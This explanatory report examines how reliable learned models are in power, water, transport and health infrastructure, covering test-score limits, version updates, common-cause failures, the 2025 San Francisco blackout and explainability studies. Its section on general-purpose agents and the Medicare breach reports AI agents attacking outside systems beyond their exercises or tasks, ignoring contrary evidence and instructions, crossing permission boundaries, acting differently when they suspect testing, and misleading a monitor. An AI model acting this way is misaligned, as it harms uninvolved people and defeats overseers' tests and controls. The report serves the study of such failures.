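A closer comparison is with the approximations in conventional software, such as the simplified grid equations that engineers often use, which treat voltages as fixed and ignore line resistance. These equations give poor answers when their assumptions are badly wrong, but engineers know what the assumptions are, so they know when to be careful. Nobody can list the equivalent assumptions for a learned model. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, notes that there is no established theory of how deep neural networks generalise to new cases.

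Simple formulas can also hold up well. *BOOST-RPF* (2026) compared several learned models with DistFlow, a linear approximation, on grids that none of the models had seen. DistFlow did about as well as the neural networks, which left little reason to install a complex neural network on a new grid. Unnoticed inaccuracy is therefore an old problem. Learned models make it worse mainly because operators are less able to tell when to expect it, a difference of degree that is still large for a company that depends on early warning.

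### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Many different models can fit the same data equally well, as the two alarm formulas do. Suppose a company forecasts demand using two thermometers on the same roof, A and B, which agree on every day in the records. One model uses A alone. Another averages the two. A third doubles A and subtracts B, which also gives the right temperature whenever the thermometers agree. No test on past data can tell the three models apart. Then one hot afternoon B sticks at 10 degrees while A correctly shows 30. The models now use temperatures of 30, 20 and 50 degrees respectively.

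Training could produce any of these models, depending partly on the parameters' arbitrary starting values. If the third model's quirk were spread over a million parameters, an engineer would find it only if she thought to test the model with a broken thermometer.

A higher test score can even lead a buyer to the wrong model. *MxGPS* (2026) describes neural networks that their developers tested on four grids absent from the training data. On the basic power-flow calculation, the models with the lowest error on familiar grids lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones, apparently because they were fitted too closely to the training layouts. Several rival models still had lower errors than the MxGPS networks on the two smallest new grids, so a worse test score does not make a model the better choice. But a company that ranked suppliers by test score alone could choose the model that loses the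 most accuracy when its grid changes.

A model can also look robust because it was inaccurate to begin with. When the task was to estimate voltages, the errors of three networks rose by only 25 to 44 percent on the new grids. These networks had been predicting roughly the average voltage every time, so they had very little accuracy to lose. Among the models that had learned to estimate voltages, even the smallest increases in error ranged from 271 to 461 percent.

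Better tests can distinguish some of these models before a company installs them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test that varies the grid's layout, the pattern of demand, and then both together. It measures both accuracy and whether the model's answers obey physical laws, such as the rule that the current flowing into each point of the grid must equal the current flowing out. Two models with the same average error can differ a lot in how well they obey these laws. Checking this doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a company could keep doing it after installation.

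Conventional products can also pass the same tests and then behave differently, as two makes of relay might when exposed to an unusual current. Statisticians have long known that ordinary regression can't separate the effects of two inputs that always vary together. A learned model differs only in degree, but it can be wrong in far more ways that the test data don't rule out, and an engineer can't narrow these down by reading the model.

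### Updates and service experience

Years of use can reveal faults that the tests missed, provided the model stays the same. If a supplier replaces its model every six months, each version runs for at most about 4,380 hours at any one site. By the 3/*n* rule, six months without a failure shows only that the version probably fails less often than about 7 times in 10,000 hours, which is roughly once every two months. Ten years without a failure across 20 versions would not improve that figure for the current one, unless engineers could show that it behaves like its predecessors.

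With conventional software, engineers can often show that a change leaves a safety function unaffected. A manufacturer that changes how a relay sends data to the control room can list the altered lines of code and show that the tripping function does not use them. When a supplier retrains a neural network, any of its parameters may change. The supplier can and should rerun the old tests, but passing them shows only that the new version handles those cases correctly.

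There seem to be no published studies of how much infrastructure models change between versions. The nearest evidence is about general-purpose models, some of which changed sharply. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave eight of them 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each model tried to attack outsiders who had nothing to do with the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the three, did in 32 percent. The institute had already warned in September, in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), that Astra behaved worse than the other two. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent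 for Mythos 5.1.

These models probably differ much more than two versions of a pump controller would, and some may have behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested. Still, anyone who had used GPT-5.5's clean record to predict GPT-6 Astra's behaviour would have been badly wrong.

Pooling records from many sites solves part of the problem. If 100 sites run the same version for six months, they collect 438,000 hours, and a record with no failures would lower the bound on the failure rate to about 7 in a million hours. But pooling helps with rare conditions only if the sites encounter them independently. Suppose a dangerous disturbance hits any given grid once in ten years on average, so the chance of one in a six-month period is about 5 percent. If the 100 sites are all on separate grids, at least one would almost certainly experience it, but if they share a single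 grid, the chance that any of them does is still about 5 percent.

Pooling also requires the sites to run the same model. If each company retrains it on local data, there are again 100 designs, each with its own short record. The companies must tell each other about failures too, and their lawyers may object to that.

A company could refuse updates and let its model's safety record grow. But new solar plants and power lines gradually change the model's inputs, so after five years the company has a long record of success in conditions that no longer exist. Retraining adapts the model to the new conditions, but the record then has to start again. Boeing faced the same problem with the 737 MAX, since its predecessors' safe flights were no evidence about its new software. The problem is worse for learned models because suppliers can replace them much more often than manufacturers redesign aircraft,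 and find it harder to show that a change is harmless.

### Shared models and common-cause failure

Backups protect a system only if they do not fail together. Suppose that two backups each fail 1 percent of the time when needed. If their failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables both. That cause alone disables both in one case in 1,000, and their remaining failures, at 0.9 percent each, coincide in less than one case in 10,000. In total, both fail in about one case in 1,000, roughly ten times as often as if their failures were independent. A third backup with the same weakness would hardly help. It would reduce the rate to one in a million if all failures were independent, but the shared cause keeps it at about one in 1,000.

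Learned models can share causes of failure. Two backups may run the same model or receive the same faulty update. Even backups from different suppliers may be adapted from the same general-purpose model or trained on the same public data. Models with different designs may also fail together. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, even the best methods did much worse under heavy load, although they were built on different principles. This suggests a shared weakness, but it doesn't show how often two of the methods would fail at the same moment.

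The same thing can happen across a whole fleet. Suppose one model runs 50 small power plants of 20 megawatts each, on a grid with 200 megawatts in reserve, and each plant has a 1 percent chance of dropping out on any hot day. If the plants fail independently, the grid will practically never lose more than ten at once, so the reserve is enough. If a tenth of the failures come from a flaw that stops every plant at once, the grid loses all 1,000 megawatts on about one hot day in 1,000. The average loss is 10 megawatts in both cases, so a company that tracked only the average would not see the difference. In an example Carchidi gives from transport, many Waymo cars stopped together during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 and seem to have overwhelmed the company's remote staff.

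Systems without AI can also fail together. Inverters disconnected at the same time during the Blue Cut fire, and separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Learned models add to the risk because many companies may end up depending on a few suppliers, and because no engineer can compare two networks line by line to look for the same mistake. A company can reduce the risk of shared failures by pairing a learned model with a device that works on a different principle, such as a fault classifier with a conventional relay. But the two may still share a current sensor, and a broken sensor could cause errors in both.

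### General-purpose agents

A pump controller that receives four pressure readings has almost no information for telling a test from real operation. A general-purpose agent reads instructions, files and messages, and it may write in its reasoning that the exercise is a simulation. That conclusion can affect what it does next. Two organisations investigated this in 2026, after agents had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests.

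In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite plenty of evidence that they were real. Researchers restarted the model at various points and altered the evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real led it to mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to judge the systems real.

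Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company's tests before release had not revealed the problem. Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. Each time Mythos 5 took such an action, it had stated that either the whole environment or the people in it were fake. This was true in the simulations, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the percentages to real situations.

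UK AISI had a similar incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines how far the incident was caused by poor alignment, meaning the model's failure to act as intended and respect the limits people have set.

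Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated responses. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that its target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

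This makes interviews a poor way to assess an agent. If an infrastructure company asks an agent whether it may bypass a safety lock, even an excellent answer reveals little about what the agent would do five hours into a difficult repair. People don't always do what they say either, but companies have had a long time to learn how far to trust them.

Another weakness of simulated tests is that an agent may behave better when it recognises that its conduct is being tested. The newer Anthropic models attacked outsiders less often than Mythos 5 did, but they were also much more likely to write that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent attack rate, by contrast, may be higher than it would be with real systems, because the model stated in 89 percent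 of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

Suppose that an agent handles 3,000 simulated grid emergencies without taking a dangerous action. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of one dangerous action per 1,000 emergencies, but only for emergencies like those in the test. If the agent behaves differently when it classifies an emergency as real, another 3,000 simulations would not help. A more realistic simulator might help, but the company could never be certain that it was realistic enough.

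Bad test results are more informative than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. The incidents support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 also wrote that real systems were simulated.

The nearest conventional counterpart is probably the software that Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to installing in its diesel cars. It detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions until the test ended. People had written that rule deliberately, so others could find it in the software. Mythos 5 had no written rule telling it to treat real people as simulated, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its training. A machine that responds to being tested without being designed to is a new kind of problem for infrastructure engineers, although managers face a similar one when staff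 behave differently during an inspection.

Anthropic's account also includes an example of how little test scores can reveal. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

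Monitors can fail along with the agent they are watching. Anthropic tested whether one of its language-model monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, it flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted the agent's mistaken claim that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. The company would therefore have had one safeguard fewer than it thought. Newer monitors that can halt an agent caught this kind of behaviour reliably, and the filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents the company tested them on.

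These results may not fully apply to a power company, because the models had been told to carry out an attack with their usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But Anthropic also tested agents on ordinary software and data tasks that they could not finish without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. An agent repairing a telephone network could easily face a similar choice if the quickest way to restore service involved equipment it had no permission to touch.

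## What has happened where AI is already in use?

Simulations can only suggest how a learned model will behave in real use. Some models have been used in hospitals, at power companies and on city streets for years, and a few of them have failed publicly.

### How far AI has spread

Pendleton and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that American infrastructure increasingly relies on AI for its core operations. This claim is hard to check, partly because "using AI" can mean anything from forecasting demand to running a power plant. The type of use matters, they explain, because a model that fails at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, but a failed control system at a utility could leave people without power or water.

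Health care has some of the better figures on AI use. In a US government analysis of survey data, 71 percent of hospitals reported using predictive AI linked to their patient records in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. Most of these systems forecast or advise. For example, a model might estimate the risk that a patient will get worse, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, though this doesn't show how many hospitals had bought them.

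Electricity companies have long used learned models for forecasting. By 1998, 35 utilities in the United States and Canada were using a neural network called ANNSTLF to predict demand. Learned control of grid equipment seems to be at a much earlier stage. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert Lee claims that companies are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, but he says only that some are "exploring" agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial equipment and so benefits if its customers are worried. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) likewise treats AI that can modify grid operations as something that may come as the technology advances. It also describes a National Academies workshop planned for October 2026 whose topics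 included how the power grid uses AI today, so specialists apparently still needed to share what they knew about current use.

New control-room software is not necessarily AI. John Phipps, who directs grid operations at CAISO, describes several new tools in *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability*. One recalculates power flows every five minutes to prepare for the next possible failure, and another shows power lines on a map of wildfires. He attributes the improvement to better modelling and more experienced staff, and doesn't mention any machine-learning model.

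Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI in routine control. Waymo, the largest American operator, has about 3,000 cars and provides tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California alone.

### Wind forecasts, cooling and driverless taxis

In 2019, Google described a system that forecasts the output of wind farms in the central United States with 700 megawatts of capacity. A neural network uses weather forecasts and past turbine data to predict their output 36 hours ahead. The system recommends how much power to commit to delivering to the grid for each hour of the next day, but it does not control the turbines. Google reported that this made the wind power about 20 percent more valuable than making no hourly commitments, so the figure doesn't show how much the network improved on a conventional forecast.

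Google's AI system for cooling its data centres at first recommended settings, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018 Google announced that the system now applied them itself. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system excludes any settings whose effects the networks predict with low confidence and chooses the combination with the lowest predicted use that stays within the operators' safety limits. A local control system checks the choice against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can switch the AI off at any time and return to conventional rules.

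By Google's own figures, the energy savings were about 12 percent at launch and grew to about 30 percent within months. The design meets most of the conditions for using equipment that nobody fully understands. The settings are bounded, the operators have a separate fallback, and temperatures usually change slowly enough for someone to intervene.

A Waymo car's software combines data from cameras, radar and laser sensors, and directly controls the steering, brakes and speed. The car can drive only in the areas and conditions that California's Department of Motor Vehicles has approved. When the software is uncertain, it can ask remote staff for guidance. Waymo says its cars have driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and have had 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers. This is impressive if the comparison is fair, but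 crash figures don't cover failures like the company's best-known one, in which cars stood still.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. PG&E hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. According to KTVU's *PG&E*, Exponent found that the building's open design and the weather had made the air inside humid, and water condensed on the back of an insulating board. Moisture, contamination and contact between the board and the arm of a circuit breaker then led to the fire. SFist (2026) adds that crews had replaced a damaged breaker the month before, after it failed a test, but had left in place a warped insulating panel with burned spots. Fires had broken out at the same substation in 1996 and 2003, according to Local News Matters. These were ordinary problems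 with electrical equipment, and AI was not involved.

The blackout also turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, the remote staff fell behind, and some cars remained stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

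A fairly small increase in requests can cause a backlog like this. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. If 18 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long, but if 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes. Waymo has not published the real numbers, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for its national fleet, or one for every 43 cars.

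Emergency workers who wanted a car moved had to call a Waymo hotline, which also had a queue. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. The first firefighters to reach the substation also had to move a Waymo car to make room for the units behind them.

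Reports of problems peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars already out still had to get off the streets. The blackout had also cut power at some Waymo facilities. Pendleton and colleagues warn that AI depends on the same infrastructure that increasingly depends on AI, and the power loss at Waymo's facilities was a small example of this.

Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports him. People had written the rule that a car should wait for an answer, and Waymo knew how many staff it had. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.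 Waymo could have seen that they might not work for hundreds of cars at once without looking inside a neural network. It did need to know how often the software would ask for help in a large blackout, but it could have estimated that from the smaller outages or a simulation.

During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. This is close to what Schulman calls an unknown known, since the city had already seen the hotline fail.

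Opacity may have contributed indirectly. Waymo can't prove that its software will judge every dark intersection correctly, which is one reason to have a person confirm its judgment. But this safeguard works only if someone is available, and one blackout caused a common-cause failure by sending requests from many cars to the same staff.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests, and can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, so the company relies more on its software at the intersections where it used to have people confirm what the car should do.

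These changes did not prevent other problems. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, California ordered the company to stop driving on freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones. The cars' learned software could have played a larger part in those encounters than in the July gridlock, since temporary lanes and barriers vary a lot, but a badly designed rule or an outdated map could cause the same behaviour.

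### PG&E's restoration times

PG&E gave customers inaccurate estimates that weekend of when their power would return, and later blamed an AI model that is usually accurate for small outages, according to SFist (2026). About 20,000 customers were still without power the next day, and 11,600 the day after.

This is the clearest case of distribution shift in the San Francisco record. A fire that cuts power to a third of a city differs from the small outages the model usually handled well. PG&E knew how many customers had lost power, so it could see how unusual the event was without knowing anything about the model's parameters. A simple rule that sent every very large outage to a human estimator would have kept the model's figure from reaching the public. The estimator might also have been wrong, but could have told people that nobody knew yet.

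PG&E executives promised more training data and a team that could quickly override the model, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The team seems the better remedy, because outages this large are rare and the company has few to train the model on.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into a system operated by Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Unlike Waymo and PG&E, which had chosen to use AI, Services Australia had never installed the agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the breach, based on emails and text messages released to parliament.

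OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian agency and failed. It then turned to a website where another agency, Services Australia, publishes Medicare statistics. It found that it could run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying much the same about personal information.

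People took a long time to find out about the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs of its agents. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness in the server on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI later apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

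Much of this was ordinary carelessness. A human hacker could have used the same hole in the server, and Services Australia could have closed it without knowing that AI agents existed. OpenAI did not need to understand how its agent worked to restrict the agent's internet access, or to phone the agency instead of emailing a public inbox.

Opacity probably did play a part in why the agent attacked at all. Someone who asks an agent to research medical spending doesn't expect it to attempt a break-in, and nobody had written a rule telling it to. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, says advanced AI systems are likely to keep behaving in ways that are hard to predict, monitor and control. It also says that even the companies developing them do not know the full extent of the risks.

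The review also found that an old safeguard, the government's procedures for malicious cyberattacks, had not worked well. The procedures were good and had been tested, but the government had not designed them to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure whether this incident was of a new kind, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. The review recommends that the government consider requiring AI companies to report such incidents within a fixed time.

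The breach affected a statistics website, not the system that pays doctors, so it is weak evidence about the danger to a power grid or a water supply. It does show a limit to what infrastructure companies can achieve by choosing their own components carefully, because a water company that rejects an opaque pump controller is still exposed to opaque agents elsewhere on the internet.

### What the incident record leaves out

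Even the best-documented incident has unreliable numbers. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the blackout area. KQED reported this as more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, also wrote that over 1,500 had stalled. But only 829 cars were there, so they averaged almost two stops each. Waymo also points out that ordinary traffic or other drivers caused some of the stops.

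Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo did not give regulators the number of stalled cars at a conference in January. It disclosed the total three weeks later, but the city still can't see how long each stop lasted or where it happened, because Waymo treats those details as confidential. The city's list has 42 incidents for the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA thinks the list misses many, since staff were too busy with the emergency to record everything. The city's records also show that emergency workers moved at least four cars, while Waymo knew of two.

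Other failures may never appear on any list. Lee claims that too many industrial companies record so little about their equipment that, after an incident, they can't determine what happened. If he is right, some of them could have blamed something else for a failure that a learned model caused. The Medicare breach might also have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not gone back through its records.

A clean record is weaker statistical evidence of reliability when some failures go unreported. Suppose companies run a model for 30,000 hours and the public hears of no failures. If every failure became public, the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below one in 10,000 hours. If only a tenth became public, that limit would be ten times higher, at one in 1,000 hours. Publicity can also make AI seem less reliable than it is, because a stalled robotaxi is more likely to make the news than a broken-down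 van.

Researchers can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how much a system has been used. Waymo publishes its miles, but there seems to be no comparable public count of hours for learned models in power or water companies. Miles can also be the wrong measure, since very few of Waymo's 100 million can have been driven in a blackout as large as that Saturday's. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each of the 1,593 long stops had happened at a different dark signal, the cars would have stalled at fewer than one in four. The true share is lower, but nobody outside the company can work out by how much.

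## Do explanations help operators?

People often respond to opacity by asking for explainable AI components. The word *explanation* can mean several things, and some help operators more than others.

An *activity display* shows what a system is doing and what it will do next, such as raising pump 3 to 80 percent and then holding it there. An *output explanation* gives reasons for one result, for example that a demand forecast is high mainly because tomorrow will be hot. A *mechanistic explanation* describes how the model turns inputs into outputs in general. A file of the model's parameters is none of these, because nobody can interpret the parameters in terms of pumps or weather.

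### Activity displays

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much operators can suffer without an activity display, even when the technology contains no learned model. Boeing's engineers knew what the software that pushed the nose down was meant to do. But *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) points out that Boeing left it out of the flight crew's manual, and nothing in the cockpit indicated that it was active. When a faulty sensor triggered it, pilots were fighting a system they could not see. The report also warns against showing everything. Electronic stability control in cars saves thousands of lives a year, and it corrects skids without notifying the driver, who has no time to read a message during a skid.

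Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, and Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, used a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room to study displays that show what the automation is doing. Their paper *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews. The automation was conventional, so the experiments tested whether seeing what a system does helps operators, not whether understanding a neural network would.

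*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments. In two of them, the automation worked on individual parts of the plant. It included interlocks that block unsafe actions, controllers that hold a temperature or pressure steady, and programs that switch on groups of components in a fixed order. Crews with the ordinary displays had to infer what the automation was doing. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to each component and announced it in words. According to the review, the transparent displays helped crews respond faster to disturbances, notice more deviations and complete more of their tasks. The crews also found the work less complex.

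The content of the messages seems to have mattered. In the earlier experiment, the messages identified which equipment had failed but not why, and the crews' awareness of the situation did not improve. In the follow-up, the messages also gave the cause, and crews rated their own awareness higher. Van de Merwe and colleagues caution that this kind of rating may partly measure confidence. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002), an older report on what appear to be the same two experiments, found a clear effect on how well the crew and the automation performed together only in the follow-up.

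The benefits disappeared in a 2009 experiment in which automation ran the whole plant. Jamieson and Skraaning explain in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) that the automation took the reactor from a cold start to 50 percent power, and the operators helped when equipment failed. With the transparent design, the operators had extra screens showing the automation's current step, alerts, upcoming actions and past actions. Without it, they had to work this out from the plant's readings. The extra screens made no difference to the crews' awareness, workload or how many goals they achieved. Crews who had the screens noticed fewer deviations and checked fewer readings.

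Skraaning and colleagues think the screens overloaded the operators and distracted them from their main work. Other explanations are possible. The crews had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, and the experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios. The screens may also have had little to correct. The researchers searched their data for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases, but after experts reviewed these, the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent.

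An AI agent that restores a telephone network would be more like the automation in the 2009 experiment than like a temperature controller. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about applying the case for transparency to agents. A company that shows operators a running list of an agent's actions should therefore test whether the operators still watch the network.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a water tank has a leak, for example, a controller can keep the level normal by pumping harder, so the tank looks normal to the operator until the pump reaches its limit. Skraaning's *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024) includes hidden faults of this kind in a long list of "systemic" failures, in which the automation may be working as designed. His group has begun a new series of simulator experiments on these failures. A display reading "level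 control active" would be accurate but wouldn't help the operator notice the leak. For that, the operator would need to see how hard the pump was working compared with a normal day.

### Reasons for a recommendation

Output explanations did poorly in a well-known experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its prediction. People who saw the formula were better at predicting what the model would do but worse at noticing its large mistakes, seemingly because they had too much information to take in.

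Later research has been more encouraging, although it has mostly used other tasks and other kinds of information. In the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people who had to accept or reject a system's proposals generally made better decisions when they could see more of its reasoning. However, 12 of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts. Only four used experts, and in two of those the experts were ordinary car drivers.

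Some types of information help more than others. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave novices an imperfect aid for avoiding ship collisions. Participants who learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used were more willing to follow it, and they performed better. In another experiment, estimates of the aid's confidence did not help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar pattern among novices receiving advice about uncrewed vehicles. An infrastructure company could apply Pharmer and colleagues' result cheaply by teaching operators during training which inputs a model uses and which it doesn't. A grid operator who knows that a forecasting model has no input for public holidays can allow for that without reading an explanation on the day.

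Very few recent experiments have included professional operators. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training used a program that proposed changes of course to keep aircraft apart. In one condition they saw only the proposed solution. In the other they also saw a heatmap of the alternatives the program had tried, coloured green where an aircraft would stay more than 7 nautical miles from the others and red where it would not. A controller could use the heatmap to check, for instance, whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right.

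Electrodes on the participants' heads indicated a slightly lower mental workload with the heatmap. Participants were also more willing to use the program with it, though this result barely reached statistical significance. In interviews, however, the experts preferred the version without the heatmap. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information, and thought it more suitable for training and planning than for live traffic.

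The experiment measured controllers' effort and attitudes, but not whether the heatmap helped them reject bad advice. Controllers who find the advice less tiring to follow may be checking it less. The program was a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate solutions, scores them by criteria that people wrote, and repeatedly combines and alters them, keeping mostly the best. Its heatmap was a fairly direct record of what the program had tried. A neural network that outputs a single course change may have no rejected alternatives to display.

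The European project AI4REALNET is developing AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic with companies such as TenneT, Deutsche Bahn and NAV Portugal. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) sets out the project's challenges and requirements but does not test whether operators make better decisions. Another of the project's papers, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues), describes GridOptions, a tool already in a grid company's control room. GridOptions presents several options with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation for the operator to accept or refuse.

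Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that this makes operators less likely to rely too much or too little on the software. That is plausible, because an operator who has to compare options can't just click "accept". But they infer this from the design, and some evidence points the other way. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), extra information improved people's performance only when it came with a recommendation. Grid engineers are used to comparing options, so they may do better without a recommendation than the people in that experiment did, but only a trial in a control room could show this.

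### How an attribution can mislead

Developers often explain a neural network's output with an *attribution*, which assigns each input a share of the output. Suppose a model estimates the risk that a transformer will overheat in the next hour, using the transformer's electrical load and the speed of its cooling fans. With a normal load and slow fans, the estimate is 10 percent. Today the load is high, the fans are fast, and the estimate is 80 percent. The operator wants to know where the extra 70 percentage points came from.

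SHAP, a popular attribution tool, is based on a method from game theory. It changes the inputs from their normal values to today's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each change. This also requires the model's estimates for two mixed cases, 30 percent for a high load with slow fans and 40 percent for a normal load with fast fans.

| Order of changes | Points due to load | Points due to fans |
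|---|---|---|
| Load, then fans | 20 | 50 |
| Fans, then load | 40 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 40 |

The operator sees a bar chart in which the fans contribute 40 points to the model's estimate and the load contributes 30. The chart describes the model correctly, but she could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the transformer. The fans are running fast because the transformer is already warm, and the model learned to use them as a sign of overheating. If she took them for the cause and slowed them down, the model's estimate would fall from 80 to 30 percent while the transformer got hotter.

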